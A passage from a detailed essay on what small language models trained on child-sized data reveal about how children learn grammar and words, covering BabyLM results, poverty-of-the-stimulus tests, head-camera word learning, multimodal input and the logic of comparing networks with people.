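Unlike reversed English, this word order has been tested in similar ways on people and networks, so it is better evidence about whether they share a bias. Both prefer the same order overall. People's preference is usually strongest for a demonstrative with an adjective, as in "those fluffy dogs", but the networks' preference was weakest there and strongest for a demonstrative with a number, as in "those two dogs". People and networks may therefore prefer the same order for different reasons.

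## Whether a child's amount of text is enough

A network can share people's preferences about word order and still need far more text than a child does to learn a language, which would make it weaker evidence of what children can learn.

### Counting words and repetitions

Children hear roughly 3 to 7 million words a year, according to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025). At that rate they hear 15 to 35 million by age five, and the paper puts the total by age 12 at up to 100 million. Meta's Llama 3 (2024) was trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, a child who heard 7 million words a year would need 1.6 million years to hear that much.

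In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on an amount of language closer to what a child encounters. The limit is 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. In the first year, about 56% of the text the organisers supplied was transcribed or scripted speech.

The limit is less strict than it sounds because a model can go through the same text many times. ELC-BERT, which won both divisions in 2023, made more than 450 passes through the 100 million words and more than 2,000 passes through the 10 million. The passes through the larger set total at least 45 billion words, which would take the same child over 6,000 years.

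The organisers at first allowed unlimited passes, arguing that people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from it. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) objects that they did not justify this idea. People go over their memories, but they don't replay all the speech they heard in childhood word for word 450 times. In 2025 the organisers capped total exposure at ten times the permitted text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) calls dozens or hundreds of repetitions "developmentally implausible" and says the cap was also meant to stop groups with more computing power from gaining an advantage through extra passes.

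Most of those passes may not have mattered much. When Wilcox and colleagues retrained ELC-BERT with only 20 passes, its scores fell slightly, to about the level of the other leading entries. But 20 passes through 100 million words still add up to 2 billion words.

### How close the best small models come

The best small models come close to the 88.6% that individual people score on BLiMP, though not to the 96.4% of a majority vote:

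| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT (2023 winner) | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT (2024 winner) | 81% | 86% |
| Winners under the 2025 cap | 71% | 77% |
| GPT-2, trained for comparison | 66% | 75% |

GPT-BERT learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. Its score after training on 10 million words is slightly uncertain, because Bazin and colleagues give 81% in their text and 71% in a table. The higher figure is plausible, since ELC-BERT reached 80% with the same amount of text.

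Wilcox and colleagues also tested Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights and a far larger training corpus, and it scored 84%. A childhood's worth of text, at least when repeated many times, can therefore be enough to match a much larger model on the grammar in BLiMP, though it has not been enough to match people. Bazin and colleagues suggest that the majority vote may be the fairer standard, because each person judged only 335 pairs and a model judges all 67,000. By that standard, the best model makes about four times as many errors as people do.

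The 2025 winners scored lower, and the cap on repetition is a likely cause. It may not be the only one. The organisers also added tests of other abilities, such as predicting reading times, so the overall winner was not necessarily the best at grammar.

The 2026 challenge has kept the two word limits and added a division for English, Dutch and Chinese (BabyLM, 2026). On 6 May 2026, the best English score on its leaderboard was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best Dutch and Chinese models had scored 81.7% and 78.6% on equivalent tests, after training on 50 million words each. Its own model, trained on up to 100 million words of French, scored 85.97% on a test of Quebec French. These scores show that small models can learn a good deal of grammar in languages other than English, but not that French is easier to learn, because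 the tests differ.

Additional text also brings smaller and smaller gains. Scaled-down versions of RoBERTa scored 59% on BLiMP after training on 1 million words of Wikipedia, 73% after 10 million and 80% after 100 million. A child hears 10 million words in one and a half to three and a half years, so a model can learn much of what BLiMP measures from the amount of language a toddler has heard.

### Four constructions that nativists care about

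A model could have a high average score and still fail on the constructions at the centre of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Wilcox and colleagues checked for this by sorting the challenge's grammar tests into those that had featured in the debate and those that had not. The 2023 entries did about equally well on both. But the tests were not designed to evaluate the argument, and the models were trained on any direct examples of these constructions that their training text contained.

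Yang and colleagues therefore built PoSH-Bench, which has 4,500 minimal pairs covering four disputed constructions:

- Question formation: "Will the man who did read the book leave?" against "Did the man who read the book will leave?"
- Islands: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" against "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- Binding, which governs what words like "herself" can refer to: "The boy said the girl likes herself" against "The boy said the girl likes himself"
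- "Wanna": "When do you wanna laugh?" against "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The last one concerns when "want to" can become "wanna". English speakers can shorten "Who do you want to kiss?" to "Who do you wanna kiss?", but they can't shorten "Who do you want to laugh?", where "who" is the person laughing.

The researchers trained networks on 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three-quarters of them transcribed speech. They deleted sentences that would directly settle the rule for questions, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?", and sentences in which a word like "herself" followed at least two nouns or pronouns. These made up 0.22% and 0.067% of the full collection, respectively. The researchers then checked 1,000 likely sentences of each kind and found that the filter had missed no direct examples for questions and six for binding, the rule for words like "herself". Islands and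 "wanna" had no direct examples that a filter could pick out. Another collection, of 100 million words, was unfiltered and contained much more written text.

The transformers chose the grammatical sentence this often, where guessing would give 50%:

| Construction | 10M words | 30M | 50M | 100M | Original GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 72% | 82% | 95% |
| Question formation | 56% | 55% | 54% | 52% | 79% |
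| Binding | 53% | 58% | 65% | 73% | 78% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 70% | 85% | 92% | 44% |

The original GPT-2 trained on 40 gigabytes of text, roughly 7 billion words. It did badly on "wanna", probably because people rarely write the word.

Models trained on more text did better on islands, but on question formation they stayed near chance and, if anything, got worse. LSTMs showed the same pattern, scoring 83% on islands and 45% on question formation after 100 million words. The original GPT-2 scored 79% on question formation, which suggests that a network of its design can learn a good deal about forming such questions, but from far more text than a child gets.

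The shortage of direct examples doesn't explain the failure. When the researchers restored those examples at their natural rate, the transformers' scores on questions changed by less than 2 percentage points at every size. Nativists and empiricists have argued for decades over whether children hear enough such sentences, but a few thousand of them gave these networks no measurable benefit. The networks probably lack something else that lets children learn the rule.

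Yang and colleagues take the above-chance scores from 10 million words as evidence that transformers can extract hierarchical structure without direct examples, but the evidence is weak for two of the constructions. A model that only counts sequences of up to five words, and so doesn't represent phrases, was trained on the same filtered text. It beat the transformer on questions, scoring 61%, and matched it on "wanna", scoring 77%. The evidence is stronger for islands, where the transformer scored 68% and the counting model 58%.

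Even there, the results were mixed. After 10 million words, the transformers were right 94% of the time about pairs such as "What did the girl see that he likes?" and "What did the girl see whether he likes?" But a model might pass this pair just by assigning "see that" a higher probability than "see whether". The transformers were right only 37% of the time about pairs such as "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" and "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?", rising to 65% after 100 million words. Yang and colleagues also cite a stricter test, in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two of the three kinds of island.

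### Children improve where the networks stall

Children's scores from older experiments look quite different:

| Construction | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 38% (3;2 to 4;7) | 80% (4;7 to 5;11) |
| Binding | 57.5% (4;0 to 4;6) | 89.4% (6;0 to 6;6) |
| Islands after "who helped" and similar clauses | 55.3% (3 to 4) | 92.5% (4 to 5) |

By age six, a child has heard perhaps 18 to 42 million words. The networks' binding score was only 65% after 50 million words and 73% after 100 million.

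Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are not directly comparable. The children produced sentences or acted out their meanings, while the networks chose between two sentences. A child who has to produce a question can go wrong in many ways, so a score of 38% doesn't mean she would do worse than chance on a minimal pair.

The trends are more informative than the levels. Children got much better at questions over about a year and a half, while the networks didn't improve at all with ten times as much text. But as four-year-olds get older and hear more words, their memory and attention also mature, which could improve their scores on these tasks even if they had known the rule all along.

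The binding average also combines very different scores. The networks scored 91% on pairs like "The boy said the girl likes herself", where the nearest noun is the right one, but only 55% on pairs like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", as though "girl" could still be what "himself" refers to. They had learned something about which nouns are close enough for a pronoun to refer to, but very little about how a noun's position inside a phrase rules it out.

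### When one gap depends on another

The networks that Yedetore and colleagues trained on about 9 million words fit this pattern. Bazin and colleagues report that when the two rules for questions conflicted, the transformer followed the phrase-structure rule 26% of the time and the LSTM 15%.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir tested the same two networks on rarer constructions. One is the parasitic gap, which is acceptable only because the sentence contains another gap. English allows "Which article did you file without reading?" but not "Which article did you file the report without reading?" The other joins two verbs with "and". "Which article did you file and read?" is fine, but "Which article did you file and read the report?" is not, because the question needs a gap after both verbs.

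On thousands of such pairs, the networks chose the grammatical sentence this often:

| Network | Parasitic gaps | Gaps joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 31% | 69% |
| LSTM | 49% | 21% |

A network that scores 21% prefers the wrong sentence quite consistently, although Bazin and colleagues summarise these results as hardly better than chance. The network may favour a verb followed by its object, as in "read the report", because nearly every sentence in its training data has that order. The transformer did well on the construction that the LSTM got wrong, so neither failure shows that 9 million words are too few for every learner.

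A nativist can reasonably use these results to say that nobody has shown how a child could learn such sentences from speech alone. The results don't establish the stronger claim that no learner without innate grammar could do it, because the networks also lacked other things that children have.

### Giving networks a head start

If children learn more than language models do from less text, perhaps they start with better expectations. Several groups have tried to build such expectations into neural networks. In 2025, for example, McCoy and Griffiths distilled the expectations of a Bayesian model, where they are explicit, into a neural network.

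Yang and colleagues tried three kinds of help on small transformers that made ten passes through 10 million words:

- Brackets: before any English, the network trained on strings such as "( [ ) ]", in which every opening bracket eventually gets a partner. This might prepare it for words that depend on much earlier ones.
- Sentence structure: a separate program analysed the grammar of each sentence, and training pushed the network's attention towards words that were close together in that structure.
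- Growing memory: the network started with a strong preference for nearby words, which faded as in the experiment of Mita and colleagues.

The network trained on sentence structure did best on BLiMP and similar tests. It also did better on questions and binding, but not on islands, where combining brackets with growing memory helped most. None of these approaches closed the gap with children across all four constructions.

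The result for sentence structure should interest nativists and worry them a little. A program that already analyses English gives a learner more help than an innate expectation that sentences have phrases would, and that help still wasn't enough. But the researchers tested only one way of building in each bias, at one size, and they accept that other versions might work better.

A network can get a head start from data that doesn't look like language. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-2 on artificial grammars, piano music, protein sequences or patterns generated by simple rules, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. With the best head starts, the network needed only about 60% as many tokens, counting both stages of training, to predict text as well as a network without a head start.

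This saving did not carry over reliably to tests of grammar, where gains were never more than about two percentage points. Even random numbers gave the network a small advantage in predicting text, so some of the benefit may come from starting with better-adjusted weights rather than from learning about structure. Extra training on English Wikipedia helped more than any of the substitutes.

The transformer in *Learning to Learn a Language* took the idea further. Its weights were trained only on 150 billion tokens from artificial "languages" and didn't change when it processed natural language. After a million bytes of Wikipedia in its context, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits to predict each further byte, depending on the language, compared with 8 for random guessing. A million bytes of English is about 170,000 words, or six days of speech at Dąbrowska's rate. This shows how much a learner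 can gain from good expectations, but not that the network had learned which auxiliary to move, and the results of Veitsman and colleagues are a reason not to assume that better prediction brings better grammar.

### Nursery talk and encyclopedias

Perhaps the networks need different text. Adults often use short sentences and common words with young children, and some researchers think this makes language easier to learn.

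Studies disagree about whether child-directed speech helps networks. Padovani and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 4.3 million words of either CHILDES or Wikipedia. According to Bazin and colleagues, both versions scored 61% on BLiMP and 61% on Zorro, a similar test that uses only words common in speech to children. The 2025 winner of BabyLM's 10-million-word division used no child-directed speech.

Yang and colleagues, on the other hand, conclude that child-style text works better for the disputed constructions. Their overall averages for transformers trained on unfiltered text support them, but much of the advantage comes from "wanna":

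| Words | Child-style, all four | Wikipedia, all four | Child-style, without "wanna" | Wikipedia, without "wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | 60.3% | 50.1% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| 30M | 62.8% | 62.7% | 63.2% | 66.1% |
| 50M | 66.9% | 61.9% | 64.1% | 65.4% |
| 100M | 74.7% | 66.1% | 68.8% | 66.2% |

Only 0.011% of sentences in the largest Wikipedia collection contain "wanna", so the networks trained on it had little chance to learn how the word is used. Without that construction, neither child-style text nor Wikipedia is consistently better, and the difference never exceeds 3 points. Yang and colleagues also write that child-style text was better for questions, but in their results the transformers trained on Wikipedia scored 4.6 to 8.5 points higher on questions at every size. Wikipedia contains few questions, but its longer sentences have more complex structure, which may have helped.

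The order of the text also seems to matter less than one might expect. Children tend to hear simpler sentences first, so many BabyLM entrants have sorted their text from easy to hard. This was the most popular approach in 2023, but Wilcox and colleagues found that it brought only marginal gains.

### What follows if the kind of text hardly matters

Bazin and colleagues argue that if language models were good models of how infants learn syntax, making the training text more like an infant's input should affect performance. Since these mixed results show no consistent effect, they conclude that models and children are "computationally distinct".

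The argument works only if children are sensitive to the difference between speech directed to them and speech directed to others, and it isn't clear that they are. Shipibo-Konibo children hear four times as much speech directed to others as to themselves. Bazin and colleagues mention similar findings about the Tsimane of Bolivia, but also evidence that overheard speech does little for children learning English. If children can acquire grammar from either kind of speech, a network that can do so resembles them in this respect.

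They can still argue that the proportion of transcribed speech should matter, even if it doesn't matter whom the speech addresses, because children's language environment consists of speech. But transcripts are text, so replacing Wikipedia with them changes the vocabulary and sentence length without adding intonation or the sound of a voice. A network that responds weakly to that change may or may not respond weakly to speech.

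Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that children's grammar does or doesn't depend on the kind of language they hear. She expects a network that learns like a child to show no overall difference with probability 0.1 if children's grammar does depend on it, and 0.9 if it doesn't. That averages to 0.5. She gives any other network a probability of 0.6. Finding no difference then lowers her s, the probability that children and the network share the relevant mechanism, from 0.5 to

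0.5 / (0.5 + 0.6) ≈ 0.45

If she were certain that children's grammar depended on the kind of language, s would fall to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.14. The argument's strength depends almost entirely on a claim about children that nobody has established.

The finding of no difference is also not secure enough to support the conclusion. Both of Padovani and colleagues' networks scored 61% on BLiMP, so they had learned too little for one to do much better than the other. On PoSH-Bench, the two kinds of text do lead to different results, but which kind does better depends on the construction, so the differences partly cancel out in the average.

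Bazin and colleagues' case is stronger when they compare results with human performance. They are right that BabyLM has not refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, and the networks' lack of progress on questions distinguishes them from children more clearly than how little it matters whether they train on Wikipedia. But they go too far in saying that models systematically favor surface rules over structural ones. One test trains a model on labels that fit both a surface feature, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and a linguistic one, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". It then measures which feature the model relied on, from −1 (surface) to 1 (linguistic). Wilcox and colleagues report 0.47 for ELC-BERT trained on 100 million words, and positive scores for nearly all the leading entries. Bazin and colleagues give 0.10 for the same model and say that most entries scored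 below zero. The two papers can't be describing the same measurement, but neither shows that every model favors the surface feature.

A more direct test of their inference would be to compare the grammar of children who are often spoken to with that of children who mostly overhear speech, then train networks on transcripts from each group. If grammar differed between the two groups of children but not between the networks trained on their transcripts, that would be evidence that children and networks learn differently.

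## What sight, sound and conversation add

A transcript leaves out most of what happens in a conversation. When a father asks his two-year-old "Do you want the ball?", she sees a ball, hears a continuous stream of sound instead of five separate words, and gets the ball if she says yes. A network trained on the transcript gets only the words. Even if the child and the network received the same number of words, these differences could distort the comparison. One of them helps the network, because someone has already divided its input into words.

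### Learning words through one child's camera

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy wore on his head at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage covered about 1% of his waking life and yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

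One part of the network turns a frame into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and utterance come from the same moment, and less alike if they don't. Nobody tells the network which word names which object, so it can learn "ball" only because balls tend to be in view when someone says the word. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning.

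Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, write out the loss for a frame v and its utterance u as

−log [ exp(v·u/τ) / Σ exp(v·uⱼ/τ) ]

The sum covers every utterance in the current batch, and τ, which they set at 0.07, controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose a frame showing a ball has a similarity of 0.3 to its own utterance, and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two in the batch. The fraction in brackets is then 0.77. If training raises the similarity to its own utterance to 0.4, the fraction rises to 0.93 and the loss falls from 0.26 to 0.07.

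To test the network, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four pictures to choose from. On 22 common words, with pictures taken from the boy's videos, it chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A network trained on the same frames and utterances, but paired at random, scored 26.7%, so the first network had learned from what was in view when people spoke. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, did only slightly better, at 66.7%.

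The network had more trouble with unfamiliar pictures. On photographs of 64 kinds of object against a white background, it scored 34.7%, while CLIP scored 99.4%. It also associated "hand" with sand, because people mostly mentioned the boy's hands when he was playing in the sand.

Like the ablations of grammar, this result shows what can be learned. The network had no built-in assumptions about what words mean and could not follow anyone's gaze, yet it linked some words to objects. But the boy's behaviour helped the network. He turned towards things that interested him, and his parents talked about what he was doing, so the video already reflected his attention.

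The network also went through the video many times, and the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected to this. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) answers that objection by reporting that a network can learn meaningful links between words and objects from a single pass through a child's recordings in chronological order.

### More children and more hours

Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with about 500 hours of automatically transcribed video from the same boy and two other children. They trained separate networks on each child's recordings and tested them on 41 kinds of thing. The best scores for the three children were 51%, 49% and 43%. On the white-background photographs, the first boy's networks scored about 36% and the other two children's scored 28% to 30%. More video helped little, and training on about three and a half times as much of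 the first boy's data gave a score of 63.2% on the original 22 words.

*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The best network scored 81.6% on white-background photographs of 60 kinds of object, but the part that processed images had already trained on about 1.7 billion pictures from the internet. When that part had learned only from the children's videos, scores were above chance but far lower. Matching words to objects therefore seems feasible for a learner that already sees well, but nobody has shown how a network could learn to see that well from a child's experience. Children might learn to see well before they learn words, or evolution might have given them a head start.

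Most of what people said did not help with naming objects. An AI model classified only 10% of the utterances as referring to something visible in the matching frame, and human checks suggested that the true figure was about 16%. When Frank and colleagues trained their best network on only the utterances the AI model had picked out, it scored 88.8%, better than with the full collection. Without such a filter, a child may still be able to tell from a speaker's gaze or gestures which utterances refer to what she sees.

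Children's progress also differed from the networks'. At 4,000 waking hours a year, the whole collection is about seven months of experience. One-year-olds have had more than that and still recognise few of the test words, but they learn them rapidly over the following year. The networks began to learn from much less experience and then improved more gradually. Frank and colleagues suggest that children speed up because their memory, attention and social understanding are developing. Adding sight alone didn't make the networks speed up, which is a reason to lower s, the probability of a shared mechanism, for word learning.

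### Whether pictures improve language

These experiments tested whether networks could match words to pictures. In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) tested whether pictures also make a network better at language itself. They trained some networks on captions alone, some on pictures paired with single words from their captions, and some on pictures with whole captions. The caption sets ranged from 64,000 to 32 million words.

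With little data, the networks that learned single words from pictures did better than text-only networks at judging which words are related and at predicting features, such as that apples are edible. They did worse at identifying parts of speech, where they barely beat a control based only on word frequency. With 32 million words, the text-only networks matched or beat them even on the tasks where pictures had helped. Pictures with whole captions brought little or no improvement over captions alone, although a child who sees a dog and hears a sentence about it should be able to use both. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that current methods are bad at combining the two kinds of information.

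For grammar, the results are even less encouraging. Amariucai and Warstadt (2024), in *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input*, suspected that earlier networks had got worse at language because they trained on short, formulaic captions and forgot more complex sentences. They therefore used Wikipedia articles with their pictures, and mixed in training on text alone. The networks' scores on BLiMP, the test of English minimal pairs, hardly changed:

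| Pictures | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 71.3% |
| 40,000 | 64.0% | 70.5% |
| 400,000 | 63.3% | 71.9% |
| 4 million | 64.5% | 70.9% |

Limited resources allowed only one run per condition, so the results don't rule out a small benefit. The pictures were also a poor substitute for a child's surroundings, since an encyclopedia seldom shows the event that a sentence describes.

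Entrants to the BabyLM challenge had no more success. From 2024, the organisers ran a multimodal track with a training set of 100 million words, half of it plain text and half text paired with images. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry to the track ever beat the models the organisers had supplied for comparison, and that it attracted too few entries. The organisers have merged the track into the main competition.

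Larger models give a more favourable result. In *Grounded Concreteness*, Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) compared Meta's Llama models with versions that can also process images, using text-only questions. The smaller vision model answered 77.5% correctly, against 68.0% for its text-only counterpart, and the gap was largest on questions about concrete things. But the vision model also had 11 billion weights instead of 8 billion and had received further training, so the gap may not be due to sight.

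### Children who cannot see

Children who are blind from birth learn the grammar of their language without seeing what people are talking about. Their first words often come late. In 2024, Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson compared parents' reports on 40 blind children with those on several thousand sighted children. The blind children's vocabularies were about half a year behind on average, with wide variation, but they contained similar kinds of words to those of sighted children.

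Blind children learn words about seeing too. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl called Kelli, who raised her hands and kept her head still when told to "look up". Sighted children in blindfolds tilted their faces upwards. For Kelli, "look" meant exploring something with her hands, not merely touching it. Zhuang and colleagues cite several studies which found that adults blind from birth have rich knowledge of what visual words mean.

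Sight is therefore not necessary for learning grammar, so lack of sight alone can't explain why a network fails to form questions. A learner may still need some form of perception. Kelli could feel a cup while her mother named it, hear where people were, and reach for what she wanted. Sighted children may also use sight to learn language, even if a blind child can learn by another route. The half-year delay suggests that sight helps with early words.

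A text-only network has no senses, which makes its successes more impressive and its failures less informative. This applies most clearly to the meanings of concrete words. The lack of senses is a weaker explanation for failures of grammar, since sight and touch seem unlikely to reveal which auxiliary verb to move. The experiments with pictures don't settle whether sensory input would help, since they may have failed only because the networks couldn't make good use of the pictures.

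### Finding the words in speech

Written English has spaces between words, but speech has no reliable pauses between them. Someone listening to an unfamiliar language often can't tell where one word stops and the next begins. Spelling also makes every "dog" identical, whoever says it and however they say it, and distinguishes "two" from "too". A child has to work all this out before she can learn which words follow which.

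One clue is how well each syllable predicts the next. If "pre" is followed by "ty" 80% of the time, but "ty" is followed by "ba" only 3% of the time, the drop suggests a word boundary. A listener could then divide "prettybaby" into "pretty" and "baby". In 1996, Saffran, Aslin and Newport found that eight-month-olds could use this kind of clue to pick out invented words from two minutes of continuous speech.

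A network can also start from sound, like the HuBERT models in the critical-period experiments. In *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021*, Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues did this in three stages, using recordings of audiobooks:

1. A network learned to predict upcoming stretches of sound and so developed its own way of representing speech.
2. A sorting program grouped these representations into 50 types, so each recording became a string of numbered units.
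3. A language model learned to predict the units, much as GPT-2 predicts pieces of words.

The resulting models could often tell a real word such as "brick" from an invented one such as "blick". On a spoken version of BLiMP, they scored only slightly above chance. Language models that received phonemes (the consonants and vowels of each word) instead of these units did better, so much of the difficulty was in converting sound into something like an alphabet.

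A network trained on text doesn't have to find word boundaries in continuous speech, so its success is weaker evidence about children. The networks trained on head-camera video had the same advantage because they also received transcripts. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that transcripts provide word boundaries but omit intonation and emphasis.

Some of a network's failures are less telling because its text lacks intonation. In "The boy who has talked can read", a speaker may pause slightly after "talked", which helps mark everything before it as one phrase. A child who noticed this would have a clue to the main-auxiliary rule that no transcript contains. But if a network fails at something that intonation doesn't mark, the failure is more telling, because the network is given separate words, while a child would also have to find the words in speech.

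### People who respond

Infants are more likely to learn an object's name if a parent says it while they are both attending to the object, according to *Shared Multimodal Input Through Social Coordination*. Feedback can also help. *Combining Unsupervised and Supervised Learning for Sample Efficient Continuous Language Grounding* describes an experiment in which two-year-olds learned names for new objects. Five minutes later, those who had received no feedback while learning picked the right object no more often than would be expected by chance.

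Conversation may matter less once a child knows some language. *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development* reviews studies of children aged 3 to 11 and concludes that they can learn particular words from video, usually about as well as from shared reading or radio. It finds that studies disagree about whether interactive video helps more. The Tseltal infants whom adults seldom address also learn words, though they can watch other people talk to one another.

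Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, argue that language models can help show what interaction adds. They treat a model trained only to predict text as an idealised statistical learner. Companies then usually train such a model further with human feedback. People rank several of its responses, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and training makes highly ranked responses more likely. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues treat this feedback as an idealised form of the feedback that children get when a listener nods, looks puzzled or asks what they meant.

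One study compared two OpenAI models, davinci, which was not trained with feedback, and text-davinci-003, which was. Both had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The dog with the cats", where people are prone to choose "are" because of the nearby plural. Across nine types of sentence, the correlation between the model's accuracy and people's was −0.04 for davinci and 0.86 for text-davinci-003. Training with feedback seems to have made the model's mistakes more like people's.

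The resemblance is weaker than the correlation suggests. On sentences like the one about the dog, text-davinci-003 was right only 28% of the time, compared with 97% for davinci. People also find these sentences hard, but they were right 85% of the time on the similar task that Futrell describes. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap because it measures whether the same types of sentence were harder for each group, not how often each group was wrong.

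It is also uncertain whether feedback caused the change. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues say only that it was "seemingly" the main difference between the models, and according to OpenAI's documentation, text-davinci-003 was built on a newer base model than davinci. The researchers doubt that feedback causes these errors in people, and suggest that the people who ranked the models' responses may have unknowingly favoured some ungrammatical ones. The experiment therefore shows at most that feedback can change a model's grammar, not that it helps a learner acquire grammar.

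### Training with a teacher

BabyLM's 2025 interaction track came closer to testing that. A small "student" model could learn from a larger "teacher", as long as it received no more than 100 million different words, including the teacher's. The student could produce up to 100 million words of its own.

Charpentier and colleagues gave an example of how this might work. In each of 20 rounds, the student read the beginnings of many passages and continued them. The teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion weights, then rewrote the continuations to make them more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student first trained on the corrected passages and then trained to prefer the teacher's versions to its own.

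Some entrants improved on this example, but Gul and colleagues report that none beat the best models trained without a teacher. This negative result is stronger because the teacher had been trained on trillions of words, and its corrections could pass on some of what it had learned. If a student had beaten those models, it would have been hard to tell whether conversation had helped or the teacher had supplied better text.

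The result is still weak evidence about children, whose conversations are quite different. Parents rarely rewrite everything a child says, and a child talks because she wants something. A two-year-old who asks for juice and gets milk learns that her request failed. Small models are also far from holding a conversation. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) describes one that, when asked what it liked to do in summer, repeated the question and added, "The months are hotter and colder." Unlike the child, the model had no goal that depended on its answer.

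When a network has learned only from text, without conversation, its successes are more impressive and its failures less informative. The lack of conversation could also affect the critical-period experiment. A Finnish woman may have little reason to correct her remaining mistakes in English if her English colleagues already understand her. But GPT-2's training adjusted its weights for every word it predicted badly, even if people would have understood it. If adults stop improving partly because they can already make themselves understood, experience could contribute to critical period effects in people without producing them in GPT-2.

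## Whether similar behaviour shows a similar way of learning

GPT-2 learned English from text, without senses or anyone to respond to it, yet it assigns higher probability to many of the sentences that English speakers prefer. A match like this can make it seem that the network learned in much the same way people do, and it is often why a researcher sets s high, believing that people and a network share the relevant mechanism.

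### What a match can prove

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to this kind of reasoning in neuroscience, where researchers compare networks with brain scans as well as with behaviour. Reduced to its steps, it goes like this:

1. If a model does what people do, its output will match human data.
2. The model's output matches human data.
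3. Therefore, the model does what people do.

Similar behaviour doesn't prove that language models learn the way people do. Inferring that it does is a fallacy called affirming the consequent, which two critics accused Piantadosi of committing. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that look the same and show the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Someone who took the microchip clock apart would not learn that the clockwork one needs winding.

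They also notice that researchers treat mismatches differently from matches. A network that classifies photographs as well as people do may call a panda a gibbon after someone alters the pixels in ways no person can see. If a match showed that the network worked like a person, this failure should show that it doesn't. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs different training or an extra component. Constantinescu and colleagues reasoned similarly when they attributed people's trouble with second languages learned late in life to something extra in people rather than to a different way of learning.

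Guest and Martin accept that data can still support a model, and they note that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as the fallacy. How much a match should raise s depends on how often other kinds of learner would produce it. Suppose a researcher starts with s at 0.5 and gives a network that shares the human mechanism a 90% chance of matching people. A match then raises s only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53 if other networks would match 80% of the time, but to 0.9 if they would match 10% of the time. "Wanna" is closer to the 80% case, since a model that only counted sequences of up to five words did as well on it as a transformer.

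### Copying the people who wrote the text

Language models can resemble people because they train on what people wrote. The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* describes a study in which people and language models learned hidden rules from feedback, such as that a shape counts if it is blue or a triangle. The language models behaved more like people than other AI models did, in both their right and wrong answers. David Badre, a cognitive scientist who did not take part, thought this suggested "similar underlying computations". Jake Russin, who also did not take part, pointed out that training to predict human language rewards a model for mimicking human thinking. It is therefore hard to tell whether the similar behaviour comes from shared principles or learned imitation.

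*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that models can pick up a human bias even from text that describes it as a bias. For example, a psychology paper reporting a human mistake could make a model more likely to make the same mistake.

In language, this kind of copying can be harder to notice. A network trained on sentences that keep related words close together may behave as if its memory faded like a person's, even though it has only learned this pattern from its training text.

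But text hardly shows which words a child says first or how long a reader looks at each word. A network that matched people on these could not simply have copied them, so the order of learning and the speed of reading are better tests than most.

### Which words come first

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, compared when children and networks learn 611 common English words. They counted a word as learned by children at the age when half of them say it, according to their parents. They counted it as learned by a network when its average surprisal during training had fallen halfway from its value under random guessing to the lowest value the network reached. For example, if a word's surprisal started at 15 bits and fell to 5, the network had learned the word when its surprisal reached 10.

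They trained GPT-2, BERT and two LSTMs, one of which could also use the words that came afterwards. The networks resembled children in some respects and not in others:

| Kind of word | Children learn it | Networks learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Earlier | Earlier |
| Found in longer sentences | Later | Later, except for one LSTM |
| Long | Later | Earlier |
| Concrete | Earlier | No earlier or later |
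| Noun | Before verbs and adjectives | After them in two networks, no clear difference in the others |

Chang and Bergen suggest that networks learn long words earlier because short words tend to have more meanings. Children start with short words, perhaps because they have to pronounce them.

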